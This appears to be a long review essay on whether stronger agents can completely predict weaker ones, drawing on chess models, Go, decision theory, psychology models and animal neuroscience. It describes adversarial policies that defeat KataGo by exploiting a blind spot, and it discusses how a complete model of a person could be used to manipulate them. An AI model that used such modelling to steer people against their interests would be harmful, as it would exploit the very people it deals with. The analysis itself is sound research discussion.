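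Stockfish matched between 33 and 41 per cent of the human moves. Reducing its search depth didn't make it better at predicting weak players' moves. At every depth, it predicted the 1900-rated players best, and the version that searched 15 plies ahead was the most accurate for players at nearly every level. Beginners therefore seem to differ from grandmasters in more than how far ahead they calculate. Versions of Leela from different stages of its training were no better at targeting a particular skill level, although the strongest matched up to 46 per cent of the moves.

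The same researchers then trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict human moves. Each learned from 12 million games played by people in one rating band. Maia's best accuracy was just under 53 per cent, and each network did best on players close to the level it had learned from. Adding even a small search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because the search steered the network away from natural-looking mistakes. Maia was less accurate when the human played a bad move, but it still predicted blunders better than Leela, whose training had taught it which moves were good but not which bad ones people find tempting.

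Later models have improved on this steadily but not dramatically. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one that takes both players' ratings into account. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories and turns each category into a list of numbers that alters how the network processes the board. Changing only the category can change the predicted move for the same position.

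In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared several models on 884,049 positions from fast games. Maia predicted 51.6 per cent of the moves, Maia-2 52.0 per cent and Allie, which reads the game as a sequence of moves, 55.9 per cent. Their own Maia-3 reached 57.1 per cent, and *Matilda* (2026) describes it as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model not designed for chess, scored 53.7 per cent on the same positions, better than Maia-2.

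Some of the improvement comes from using more than the current position. Maia-3 became substantially more accurate when it also received the previous seven positions, which may reveal a player's plan, but adding earlier positions brought no significant gain. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that also uses the clock. It predicted 55.2 per cent of moves on its own test, compared with 47.6 per cent for a version that used only the position.

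Training a model on a particular player's games also helps it predict that player's moves. *Matilda* reports that further training on one person's games added 4 to 5 percentage points to Maia's accuracy but required at least 5,000 games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) gained about two points from 20 games by starting from a model of similar players.

The 57 per cent figure is an imperfect measure of how well a model captures human play. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that move accuracy ignores the natural variability of human choice. If someone would play one move 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, even a perfect model that has to name one move will be right only 60 per cent of the time. A model can also predict many moves correctly and still miss a human habit. *Modeling the Centaur* checked Maia for biases that chess writers have described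 and found most of them, but Maia was no more reluctant than Leela to move pieces backwards.

Prediction on this scale is far from containment, and it depends surprisingly little on playing strength. Stockfish would beat almost any of these players but predicts fewer than half of their moves. Maia predicts them better because it was trained on human games.

### Planning against a shallower opponent

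Minimax assumes that the opponent will find the best reply that the program itself can find, so it uses no separate model of the opponent. A program that knows its opponent is weaker can sometimes do better with opponent-model search, which uses a model of the opponent to predict each reply and then scores that reply with the program's own deeper search. On its own turns, the program still chooses the move with the highest score.

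Suppose Black is choosing a move just before the position in the first table. Black can play a solid move that leads to an advantage of half a pawn, or leave the pawn where the queen can take it. If Black leaves the pawn, minimax predicts that White will retreat the knight and the game will be level, so it selects the solid move. But if Black knows that White looks only two plies ahead, Black can run the same two-ply search, predict that White will take the pawn, and expect to come out three points ahead. Opponent-model search therefore selects the move that leaves the pawn.

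If the model is wrong and White declines the pawn, Black gets a level game instead of the 0.5 advantage from the solid move. Let p be the probability that White takes the pawn. Black's expected gain from the bait is 3p, so the bait is better than the solid move only if p is greater than one in six. Black would need a much more reliable model to justify a bait that loses badly to the right reply.

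Errors also accumulate over several moves. If a model has a 57 per cent chance of predicting each reply correctly, and its errors are independent, it will predict four replies in a row only about one time in ten. Against people, a program would do better to assign probabilities to several replies than to rely on a single prediction.

### How weak players beat Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a group of the opponent's stones by completely surrounding it. The best programs play far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that reliably beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to defend the ring in time and loses all of it.

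*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes the attacker's strategy as very weak and notes that it loses to amateurs. Yet the attacker won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, which implies a lead of about 600 points by the Elo formula. No single rating scale can represent these results, because KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. The arithmetic relating search depth to results works only when a player is about equally strong against every opponent.

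The attacker found this strategy by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, using a form of opponent-model search. Whenever its search reached one of KataGo's turns, it queried KataGo's own network to see what it would do. It could do this for any position, though it couldn't inspect the network's internal values. This doesn't contradict Vinge's Principle, because being able to query the network was equivalent to having a second copy of Deep Blue.

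People can also carry out the attack without a computer. One of the researchers behind the 2022 paper, a Go expert, learned it from the program's games and used it to beat several superhuman programs convincingly. He only had to know that they would neglect the ring, not where they would place each stone. Even a novice can learn to defend against the attack, so in these positions an ordinary player can see a better move than KataGo's. By Arbital's definition, KataGo is not instrumentally efficient relative to that player.

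More search didn't remove the flaw. Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs only 64 visits to play at a superhuman level, but the attack in the 2022 paper worked even when KataGo used up to ten million. If the network wrongly scores the ring as safe, a deeper search that relies on those scores can repeat the mistake.

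In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with such rings to start a small share of its training games. The new versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against these versions and tried two other repairs. In one, they alternated nine times between training a defender and training an attacker. Separately, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a design originally made for images. The table shows how often an attacker using a ring beat each program.

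| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. Another attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defender, beat the nine-round version in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. Defending against any one fixed attacker took little computation, but small changes to the ring, which hardly matter to a human defender, were enough to defeat the program again. One new attacker needed no ring. It got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason, which brought a dead group of the attacker's back to life, and it won 91 per cent of games at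 512 visits.

The developer of KataGo had suggested that KataGo's type of network uses a local method to judge whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. The transformer's defeats count against that explanation. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect the training, in which the programs played opponents with the same strength and way of reasoning. Such an opponent is unlikely to try a strategy that loses to amateurs.

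## When a stronger agent can model a weaker one completely

Being stronger than another agent isn't enough to model it completely. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, predicts fewer than half of the moves of people it would easily beat. In *Diagonalization*, Oliver Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, calls one agent "strictly more competent" than another if it can, with little effort, predict everything the other will do, including how the other will react to its attempts at prediction. In the extreme case, the stronger agent can do this as many times as it likes, and so has a complete model of the weaker one.

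### Treating an agent as part of the environment

Imagine a car dealer who has a complete model of one of his customers. He knows that she will walk out if he asks for £9,000, haggle him down to £6,800 if he asks for £8,000, and pay £7,400 without arguing if he asks for that and mentions another buyer. He can try out every approach in his head and pick the most profitable one. He can choose what to say in the same way that a builder who knows how far a beam bends under each load can choose the load. He doesn't need to think of the customer as an opponent with plans of her own.

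If there are only a few approaches and the customer's reactions never vary, the dealer can check every approach. For harder cases, Habryka suggests something like gradient descent, in which the dealer starts with one approach and keeps making small changes that improve the predicted result.

The definition of a complete model has to include the customer's reactions to being predicted. Suppose she has read a guide to dealers' tricks and expects the dealer to invent another buyer. A dealer whose model of her leaves this out will lose the sale, but one who models her completely knows what she expects and does something else. Using her prediction to do what it rules out is called diagonalisation.

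The customer can still limit her losses by using minimax, which means choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. For example, she can decide beforehand to pay no more than £6,500, the price in a published list, and to leave if the dealer insists on more. The dealer will predict this too, but he can't get more than £6,500 out of her.

### How the weaker agent can raise the cost

Outside the extreme case, the dealer has to work to predict the customer. He needs information about how she thinks so that he can build a model of her, and he has to run the model to see what she would do. He also has to find something to say that reliably produces the reaction he wants.

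She can make the information harder to get by telling him nothing about her budget or by avoiding him altogether. A commenter on Habryka's essay gives the example of President Truman removing suspected Soviet spies from the US government. This cut off their access to secrets and stopped them from steering the government into bad decisions.

She can force the dealer to run his model more times by behaving erratically. One run is enough if she always does the same thing in the same situation, but if she chooses at random between two responses, he needs nearly 400 runs to be 95 per cent confident of knowing the probability of each to within five percentage points.

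She can also ignore whatever the dealer can most easily control, such as anything he says about other buyers. He then has to search longer for words that work on her, but if there really is another buyer, she will ignore that warning too.

Erratic behaviour stops working once the dealer can model her completely, because the model includes her whims. If she storms off and buys a van, the dealer already knew that she would, and may have provoked her because he earns more on vans. The same commenter points out that hackers look for strange situations that a system's designers never considered, and that confidence tricksters try to get people to depart from procedure. Someone who can be modelled completely does better to do less and stick to a fixed routine, because that leaves fewer actions for the other side to steer them towards.

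Habryka acknowledges that the model is crude. It contains only two agents, but many of the best defences against a cleverer opponent involve other people, such as a friend who is a mechanic. He also says that unlimited prediction with little computation conflicts with the limits of what anything can compute, and that he doesn't know how to weaken the definition to make it more realistic.

### Nesov's objection to ranking agents

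Vladimir Nesov replied that there is probably no useful ordering of agents by size in which the bigger ones can predict the smaller. The word "contains" suggests such an ordering. Nesov's 2012 post is the earliest use of "diagonalization" in this sense that Habryka could find.

Nesov illustrates this with two computer programs. The first is written in Python and prints the second, which is written in Java. The second prints the first. Each program produces a complete description of the other, and neither is bigger in any relevant sense. This is possible because a program can store a piece of text once and use it twice, both as instructions to follow and as text to print. Neither program then needs to contain a complete copy of the other, which would require each to be longer than the other.

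He adds that prediction fails only when an agent sets out to defeat it. No program can correctly predict whether every other program will eventually stop, because someone can write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. But one can often prove that a particular program will stop. Defeating a prediction doesn't show that an agent is bigger than its predictor, since an agent can use the same method to make its actions unpredictable to itself.

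Sometimes the more capable agent has a reason to let the less capable one predict it. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave a smaller sum lying beside it. The predictor is usually assumed to be almost infallible, but Nesov considers a version in which it is weaker than you. If you reason in ways it can't follow, it may leave the box empty, so you have to keep your thinking simple enough for it to predict you.

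Habryka answered that he hadn't meant to propose a strict ordering, though his talk of bigger and smaller agents had suggested one. His definition can still describe how one particular agent may relate to another. The two programs aren't counterexamples, because neither changes what it does in response to the other. When each agent gains by defeating the other's predictions, they can't both contain each other, for reasons to do with mutual prediction. But in most pairs of agents, neither will contain the other.

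### Knowing what another agent knows

The dealer might predict everything the customer does without learning everything she knows. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to define what it would mean for the people checking an AI system to be at least as well informed as the system. He called this relation epistemic dominance.

The obvious definition, that one reasoner's estimates are more accurate about everything, asks too much. Even learning something true can make an estimate worse. A doctor who learns that a patient is only 30 will think a heart attack less likely, and this patient may be having one. Christiano therefore defines dominance from the point of view of an observer. Let E stand for the observer's expectations, and E₁ and E₂ for those of two reasoners. The first dominates the second if

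E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every quantity X that has a limited range and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two reasoners' beliefs. In words, whatever you learn about what the two of them think, your best estimate of X is whatever you expect the first one's estimate to be.

Suppose Ann says there is a 70 per cent chance of rain and Ben says 20 per cent. If Ann dominates Ben from your point of view, you should also say 70 per cent. If hearing Ben's figure would lower your estimate to 60, you think he has noticed something that Ann hasn't, and she doesn't dominate him.

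Ann's beliefs are whatever she answers when asked, but Ben might not answer honestly, or might be a chess program that can't answer at all. Christiano therefore requires Ann to do at least as well as any beliefs that someone could reasonably attribute to Ben. If the program's move makes sense only if Black wins a certain line of play, the program counts as believing that Black wins that line.

Knowing everything a weaker agent knows is different from being able to predict its behaviour. A grandmaster may know everything a beginner knows about a position but be unable to guess which blunder the beginner will make. It can also be possible to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing what it knows. Christiano imagines a program that simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice inside it. The program could predict every movement in the room, but anyone reading its output would have to work out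 which atoms were Alice and what her movements meant before learning anything about her.

Christiano hopes that a reasoner with only slightly more computing power than another can dominate it. He is fairly optimistic when the other reasoner makes deductions that people could follow, and more worried about computations that "just work". His example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a huge table of numbers according to mathematical rules. The program's past accuracy might justify trusting its forecasts, but most of the numbers would represent things other than the forecasts, and someone would have to discover what each one stood for.

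One commenter objected that nobody can infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour when it makes mistakes. A chess program that gives away its queen may want to win and believe the sacrifice works, or want to lose and believe it doesn't. Christiano replied that he doesn't need to choose between these interpretations, because a dominating reasoner has to match the beliefs under every reasonable one. That answers the objection only if someone can say which interpretations are reasonable, which he calls the least formal part of his definition.

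Another commenter imagined that you have just thought of a random number. From your point of view, nobody else can dominate anyone on what the number is, because only you know it. Christiano accepts that, on his definition, a dominating reasoner must know every fact the observer knows.

### Missing data and private randomness

The secret number is also a problem for containment, because intelligence can't make up for information that an agent can't get. *More on Predicting Agents* describes a simple case in which an agent acts according to a polynomial of degree k, and a predictor can represent polynomials up to degree j. The predictor will usually be wrong if j is less than k. If j is at least k, it can in principle predict the agent perfectly, but only after seeing enough of the agent's behaviour.

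Suppose the agent's first three actions are 1, 4 and 9. A predictor that can represent only straight lines sees 1 and 4 and expects 7. One that can represent quadratics, and knows that the agent uses one, needs all three actions to be sure the next will be 16. A predictor that has to allow for polynomials of degree five needs six actions. Being able to consider more possibilities doesn't reduce the amount of evidence a predictor needs, and may increase it.

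Even complete knowledge of an agent isn't enough to predict its choices if they are truly random. If you choose between rock, paper and scissors by rolling a die after your opponent has committed to a move, the opponent can know exactly how you decide and still win only a third of the time. Strictly speaking, your opponent can't model you completely, though it can know the odds of everything you might do. An agent without dice can calculate numbers that look random and take a lot of computing power to reproduce. Against an opponent with more computing power, it also has to keep the calculation's starting number secret.

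Choosing at random protects a weaker agent only when it has several roughly equally good options. A customer who tosses a coin to decide whether to pay £9,000 for a car worth £6,500 will overpay by £2,500 half the time.

### People who adapt to forecasts

People change their behaviour when they learn about a prediction. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an election forecast that alters turnout. Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. She loses a fifth of a point for every point above 50 that a published forecast gives her, because some of her supporters stay at home. If the forecaster publishes 60 per cent, the candidate gets 58.

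In this case the forecaster can solve the problem by finding a forecast f that equals the result it produces. Solving f = 60 − 0.2(f − 50) gives 58.3 per cent, which will be right if published. But if voters would elect the candidate only when she was forecast to lose, any published prediction of the winner would be wrong, and the forecaster could be right only by keeping the prediction private.

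Trivedi and colleagues argue that AI developers generally ignore this kind of feedback. Developers train a system on past records and test it on fixed questions, as though nobody would respond to it. In the usual model, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the system takes action a. Once people know how the system behaves, that probability also depends on its policy π, meaning its general way of acting, and becomes P_π(s′ | s, a). The more aggressively the system exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, several restaurant-booking programs reserve tables they may not need, the restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables stand empty in restaurants that are listed as fully booked.

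An agent that contained everyone involved would have predicted all of this, because it would also contain their reactions. The argument therefore applies to agents that have learned from the past how people behave but not how they will respond to something new. Part of the problem is missing data, since there are no records of how people respond to a system until someone uses it. Even knowing how each person reacts may not be enough, because people who adapt to one another may settle into any of several stable patterns, and small details such as timing may decide which.

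### Chaos

In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use the weather as an example. After about ten days, a detailed simulation of the atmosphere predicts the weather less well than historical averages for the place and time of year.

If the error at the start is ε, then after a time t it is about εe^(λt), where λ measures how fast errors grow. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches some limit Δ, which happens after a time

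T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε).

If you measure the starting point a thousand times more accurately, T increases by ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day, and the thousandfold improvement adds about ten days to T. Adding another ten days would require measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits this process, because nobody can measure both the position and speed of every particle exactly.

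It isn't clear how far this applies to people. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not others, and nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny differences into different decisions. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict, and that this would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate.

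Several commenters were unconvinced by the last step. A good pinball player can't predict the ball far ahead either, but keeps it where the flippers can reach it. Small pushes have large effects in a chaotic system, so someone who keeps measuring and correcting it may be able to control it with very little force. Another commenter replied that this works only while the controller stays in contact with the system, and that anyone who reacts faster can undo the corrections. The car dealer is in a similar position to the pinball player because he only needs to predict how the customer will respond to his next sentence, and he can watch her face as he speaks. So although chaos is a strong reason to doubt that anyone could predict a person's whole future, it is a weak reason to doubt that they could manipulate that person during a conversation.

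### How well AI systems predict people

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt so far to predict human behaviour across many tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Centaur* and built it from Llama 3.1, an open language model made by Meta. Nature published a later version of the paper as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). The researchers rewrote 160 psychological experiments as plain text, including what each participant saw and chose, covering 60,092 people and more than ten million choices. They then trained Llama further to predict the choices, using data from 90 per cent of the participants and keeping the other 10 per cent for testing.

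Each model's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made, averaged over all choices. A lower score means better predictions, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and the models psychologists had designed for particular tasks 0.56. The table converts these averages, and those from three tests on experiments outside the training data, back into probabilities.

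| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the familiar experiments. But Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison puts those models at a disadvantage, because psychologists normally fit them to each individual rather than using them to predict the behavior of people they weren't fitted to.

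These figures fall far short of containment. A model that typically gives each actual choice a probability of 64 per cent gives a run of ten choices a probability of about 1.2 per cent, compared with about 0.4 per cent for the psychologists' models and 0.1 per cent for random guessing between two options. Centaur uses a language model from 2024, so a newer one might well do better, although some of the remaining error may be real randomness that no model could predict.

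Many of Centaur's critics object to calling it a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, and would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, even non-human data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether matching people's choices means sharing the mechanisms behind them. The objection matters to psychologists, but a model can predict people's choices without sharing those mechanisms.

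A more serious problem for containment is that Centaur may depend on being given the person's latest choices. In one test by Namazova and colleagues, a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, and these odds swap after 50 turns. A model that nearly always repeats the player's last choice will predict most turns correctly, because players seldom switch. If it plays by itself, it keeps choosing the same machine.

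Centaur predicted the next choice in this task better than Llama did, although the choices came from a simulated learner rather than real people. When Namazova and colleagues fed Centaur its own choices instead, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Llama behaved more like the learner, despite its worse predictions. In a second task, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task, using different statistics. The dealer needs the ability that these results put in doubt, because to plan a conversation he has to predict the customer's fifth answer before she has given her first.

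Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions given to participants. They took the four tasks in which it had matched human choices best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to press J every time. Centaur still predicted the participants' original choices better than the psychologists' models did in all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of choices, it still did better in two. Centaur was more accurate with the proper instructions, so it does use them, but much of its success seems to come from patterns in the choices themselves, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

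Those patterns are real facts about people, and it is reasonable to use them to predict what someone will do next. But people who had really received the order would mostly have pressed J, and Centaur kept predicting that they would behave as before. A dealer with a model like this could guess a customer's habits, but he couldn't rely on it to predict how she would respond if he said something different.

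## What animal minds show about modelling across a gap

People compare humans with animals to make two unrelated points about capability gaps. The first is that being more capable overall doesn't seem to let an agent model every other mind, since biologists are far cleverer than bats and worms and still can't model them completely. The second is that people might have no idea what a superhuman mind is doing, just as an ant has no idea what the humans around it are doing.

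People can fail to model a less capable animal in several ways. A dog's owner may predict almost to the minute when it will stand by the door, without knowing what a lamp post smells like to it. She can't predict which way it will run in the park tomorrow, but that may only be because she doesn't know where the squirrels will be. Failing to predict behaviour, failing to grasp an experience from the inside and lacking data are different problems, and a cleverer observer would not necessarily do better at all of them.

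### Bats and ticks

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote about bats because most people think they have experiences, yet they perceive the world through a sense we lack. Most bats find their way by calling and listening for echoes. You can imagine having webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic and catching moths in your mouth. Nagel argued that imagining this only tells you what it would be like for you to live as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

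Nagel's explanation is that an experience belongs to a point of view, while physical science progresses by moving away from any particular point of view. A Martian without eyes could learn all the physics of lightning, because lightning is more than the way it looks. But a description that leaves out the bat's point of view also leaves out the bat's experience. Nagel thought intelligent bats would have the same trouble understanding us.

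Laurence Nemirow, reviewing a book of Nagel's essays in 1980, replied that knowing what an experience is like is an ability to imagine it. On this view, a zoologist who can't imagine sonar is like a swimming coach who can't swim. The zoologist lacks a skill but hasn't missed any fact about bats. Philosophers still dispute this, since someone who sees colour for the first time seems to learn something as well as gain a skill.

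A zoologist can predict what bats do even with no idea what sonar is like. A horseshoe bat hears best in a narrow band of frequencies. As it flies towards a wall, its own motion raises the pitch of the echo, so the bat lowers its call to keep the echo in the band. If v is the bat's speed and c the speed of sound, the echo's frequency is (c + v)/(c − v) times that of the call. For a bat flying at 5 metres a second, with sound travelling at 340, the ratio is 345/335, or about 1.03. A bat that hears best at 83 kilohertz should therefore call at about 80.6.

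The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular species perceives it and acts in it. His best-known example, from a 1934 book, is a tick waiting on a twig. It drops when it smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off. If it lands on something warm, it looks for a bare patch and starts to suck. It will drink any liquid at the right temperature, because it has no sense of taste. It doesn't respond to a deer's colour or the sound of its hooves. A naturalist can easily predict the tick once she knows which few signals it responds to, and she can discover these by experiment, without sharing the tick's point of view. If she assumed that it perceived the wood as she does, she would get its behaviour badly wrong.

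### The worm

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a good test of how much data a prediction needs. It is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count. Researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of them in 1986. Even so, according to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, the relationship between the wiring and the worm's neural activity and behaviour remains unresolved.

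*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to simulate the worm *C. elegans*. OpenWorm, started in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the worm's neurons inside a simulated body, which moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. Neither comes close to reproducing the worm's full behaviour, which includes learning and sleep.

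Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to forecast the worms' neural activity. The forecasts stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, forecasting nine times as many steps, or about two minutes, would take nearly five doublings, to roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the networks would forecast neural activity without accounting for what the worm was sensing or doing.

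The wiring diagram leaves out a lot of what a simulation needs. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, researchers used light to activate neurons and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. They then tried to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. The number of synapses between two neurons predicted this poorly. A model that followed every indirect path through the wiring did better, but still fairly poorly, and the measured responses did best.

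One reason is that many signals don't travel through synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, chemical messengers that can reach neurons with no direct connection to the sender. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no simulation of the worm includes them. Another is that two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections, and the 1986 diagram combines several animals.

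These failures come mostly from a lack of measurements. A cleverer observer might get more out of the existing recordings, but couldn't deduce the strength of a connection that nobody has measured. Diagonalisation doesn't explain the failures, because the worm doesn't try to defeat anyone's predictions.

### The fly

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons, yet some simulations of its brain have done surprisingly well. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult brain with more than 127,000 very simple neurons. They took the connections from a wiring diagram and adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. The main tests concerned which neurons make a fly feed or groom its antennae, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model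 could predict a fly's next move.

In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a company that wants to emulate brains, said, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Shiu and others had connected Shiu's brain model to a virtual body, which walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and ate. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* objects that the brain model only chose between routines, while ready-made controllers moved the legs. A script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) concedes much of this. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and the visual activity shown in the video had little effect on the fly's behaviour.

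A later experiment included a control that addresses part of this objection. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons from one fly's brain and nerve cord, keeping every setting from Shiu's model. Their virtual flies searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour, with walls in the way, and reached 95 per cent of them. When the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, while keeping the number and type of each neuron's connections, the flies reached only 18 per cent, so the details of the wiring clearly mattered.

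But a rule written by hand determined which way to turn, by comparing the smell on the left and right. The network supplied only a number for how attractive the smell was. The 95 per cent also measures an outcome, and a real fly might reach the same sources by quite different turns.

Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose role in real flies is already known, and seven passed. One that did not pass should carry the signal for an emergency take-off to the muscles. In a real fly, an electrical connection helps carry this signal, but the wiring diagram records only chemical synapses. When the researchers added the connection by hand, the signal got through.

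The simulated fly also learned to avoid a smell after a punishment signal, whether or not the two occurred together. This happened because too many cells were active in the part of the brain where the fly stores associations with smells. A smell activates 5 to 10 per cent of these cells in a real fly, but it activated 68 per cent in the simulation, and most of those stayed active even without the smell. The researchers fixed this by weakening one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength.

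*Connectomes*, a review of research on brain wiring diagrams, describes the diagrams as necessary but not sufficient for simulating a brain. A simulation has to assume how the neurons behave, and it represents the brain in a single state, whereas a hungry fly and a well-fed one respond differently to the same banana.

### Chimpanzees, numerals and games

Chimpanzees may be better than people at some tasks. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa tested a young chimpanzee called Ayumu, who had learned the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. He got about 80 per cent of trials right, whether he had seen the numerals for 0.65 seconds or 0.21. University students matched him at 0.65 seconds but got about 40 per cent right at 0.21.

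Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) gave two people extended practice, and they became as accurate as Ayumu at the shortest display time. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the original difference was due to species and how much to practice.

Christopher Martin and colleagues (2014) had pairs of chimpanzees play a game in which each chose left or right. One got food if the choices matched, and the other if they differed. Suppose the matcher gets three pieces of apple for matching on the left and one for matching on the right, while the other player gets two for any mismatch. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the matcher chooses left half the time, because the other player could exploit any preference by choosing the opposite side. The other player chooses left only a quarter of the time, so the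 matcher averages ¾ of a piece on either side (3 × ¼ = 1 × ¾).

In games of this kind, the chimpanzees' choices were closer to equilibrium than those of human players in Japan and Guinea. The chimpanzees were used to touchscreen tasks and played many rounds, so practice may explain some of the difference.

If the results hold up, they show that chimpanzees are more capable than humans in some respects, but not that humans can't model chimpanzees. Anyone who writes down the numerals before the squares cover them can predict the order of Ayumu's touches about 80 per cent of the time, much better than they could predict an unpractised student's when the numerals are shown for the shortest time. The chimpanzees' choices in the game may be harder to predict, but so are those of anyone who chooses at random.

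Human attempts to model less capable animals are good evidence that greater overall capability doesn't guarantee containment, the complete prediction of another agent's behaviour with little effort. They are much weaker evidence that complete prediction is impossible. Biologists predict the tick easily, and more measurements should improve the forecasts for the worm and the fly. Only Nagel's problem of what the bat experiences would remain however much data anyone collected, and an observer may not need to solve it to predict what the bat will do.

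### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer asks whether people could give sensible instructions to an AI system as far above them as they are above ants. Such a system would probably have options that no human could have thought of, so no human can give an example of one. Conitzer therefore puts humans in the AI system's place and ants in the place of humans. He supposes that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as the ants understand it, and writes short memoirs by these humans.

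In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants' colonies and spear anteaters. When some ants start dying of a disease, the humans carry on as before. They have never studied disease, because the ants' idea of help covered only immediate tasks such as building and defence.

The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, but their motive is the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony. So they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them next to the ants and spear them, though some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants first. Conitzer points out that in the usual stories about badly chosen goals, such as an AI that turns everything into paperclips, people could have foreseen the result. The ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

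In a later memoir, the humans may study whatever they like but may take only actions an ant would recognise. They identify a deadly fungus and steer infected ants away from the colony. They may not use an antifungal drug, because it is too far beyond anything the ants could understand, and many colonies collapse.

The last memoir removes this restriction, and the humans try to do what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, after much disagreement, that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about what the ants would want here, because an ant that could understand the question would no longer be much like an ant.

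Together the memoirs describe ants who must either limit the humans to what ants understand, and so lose most of the help humans could give, or lose their say in what happens.

Conitzer concedes that real ants could never bring any of this about, and that humans and ants both evolved, whereas people build AI. He also acknowledges that he may have missed a better arrangement and that he assumes people won't enhance their own brains. He suggests that many researchers have a more modest system in mind, such as one far ahead of people in speed or engineering but not in everything. People might be able to give such a system useful guidance.

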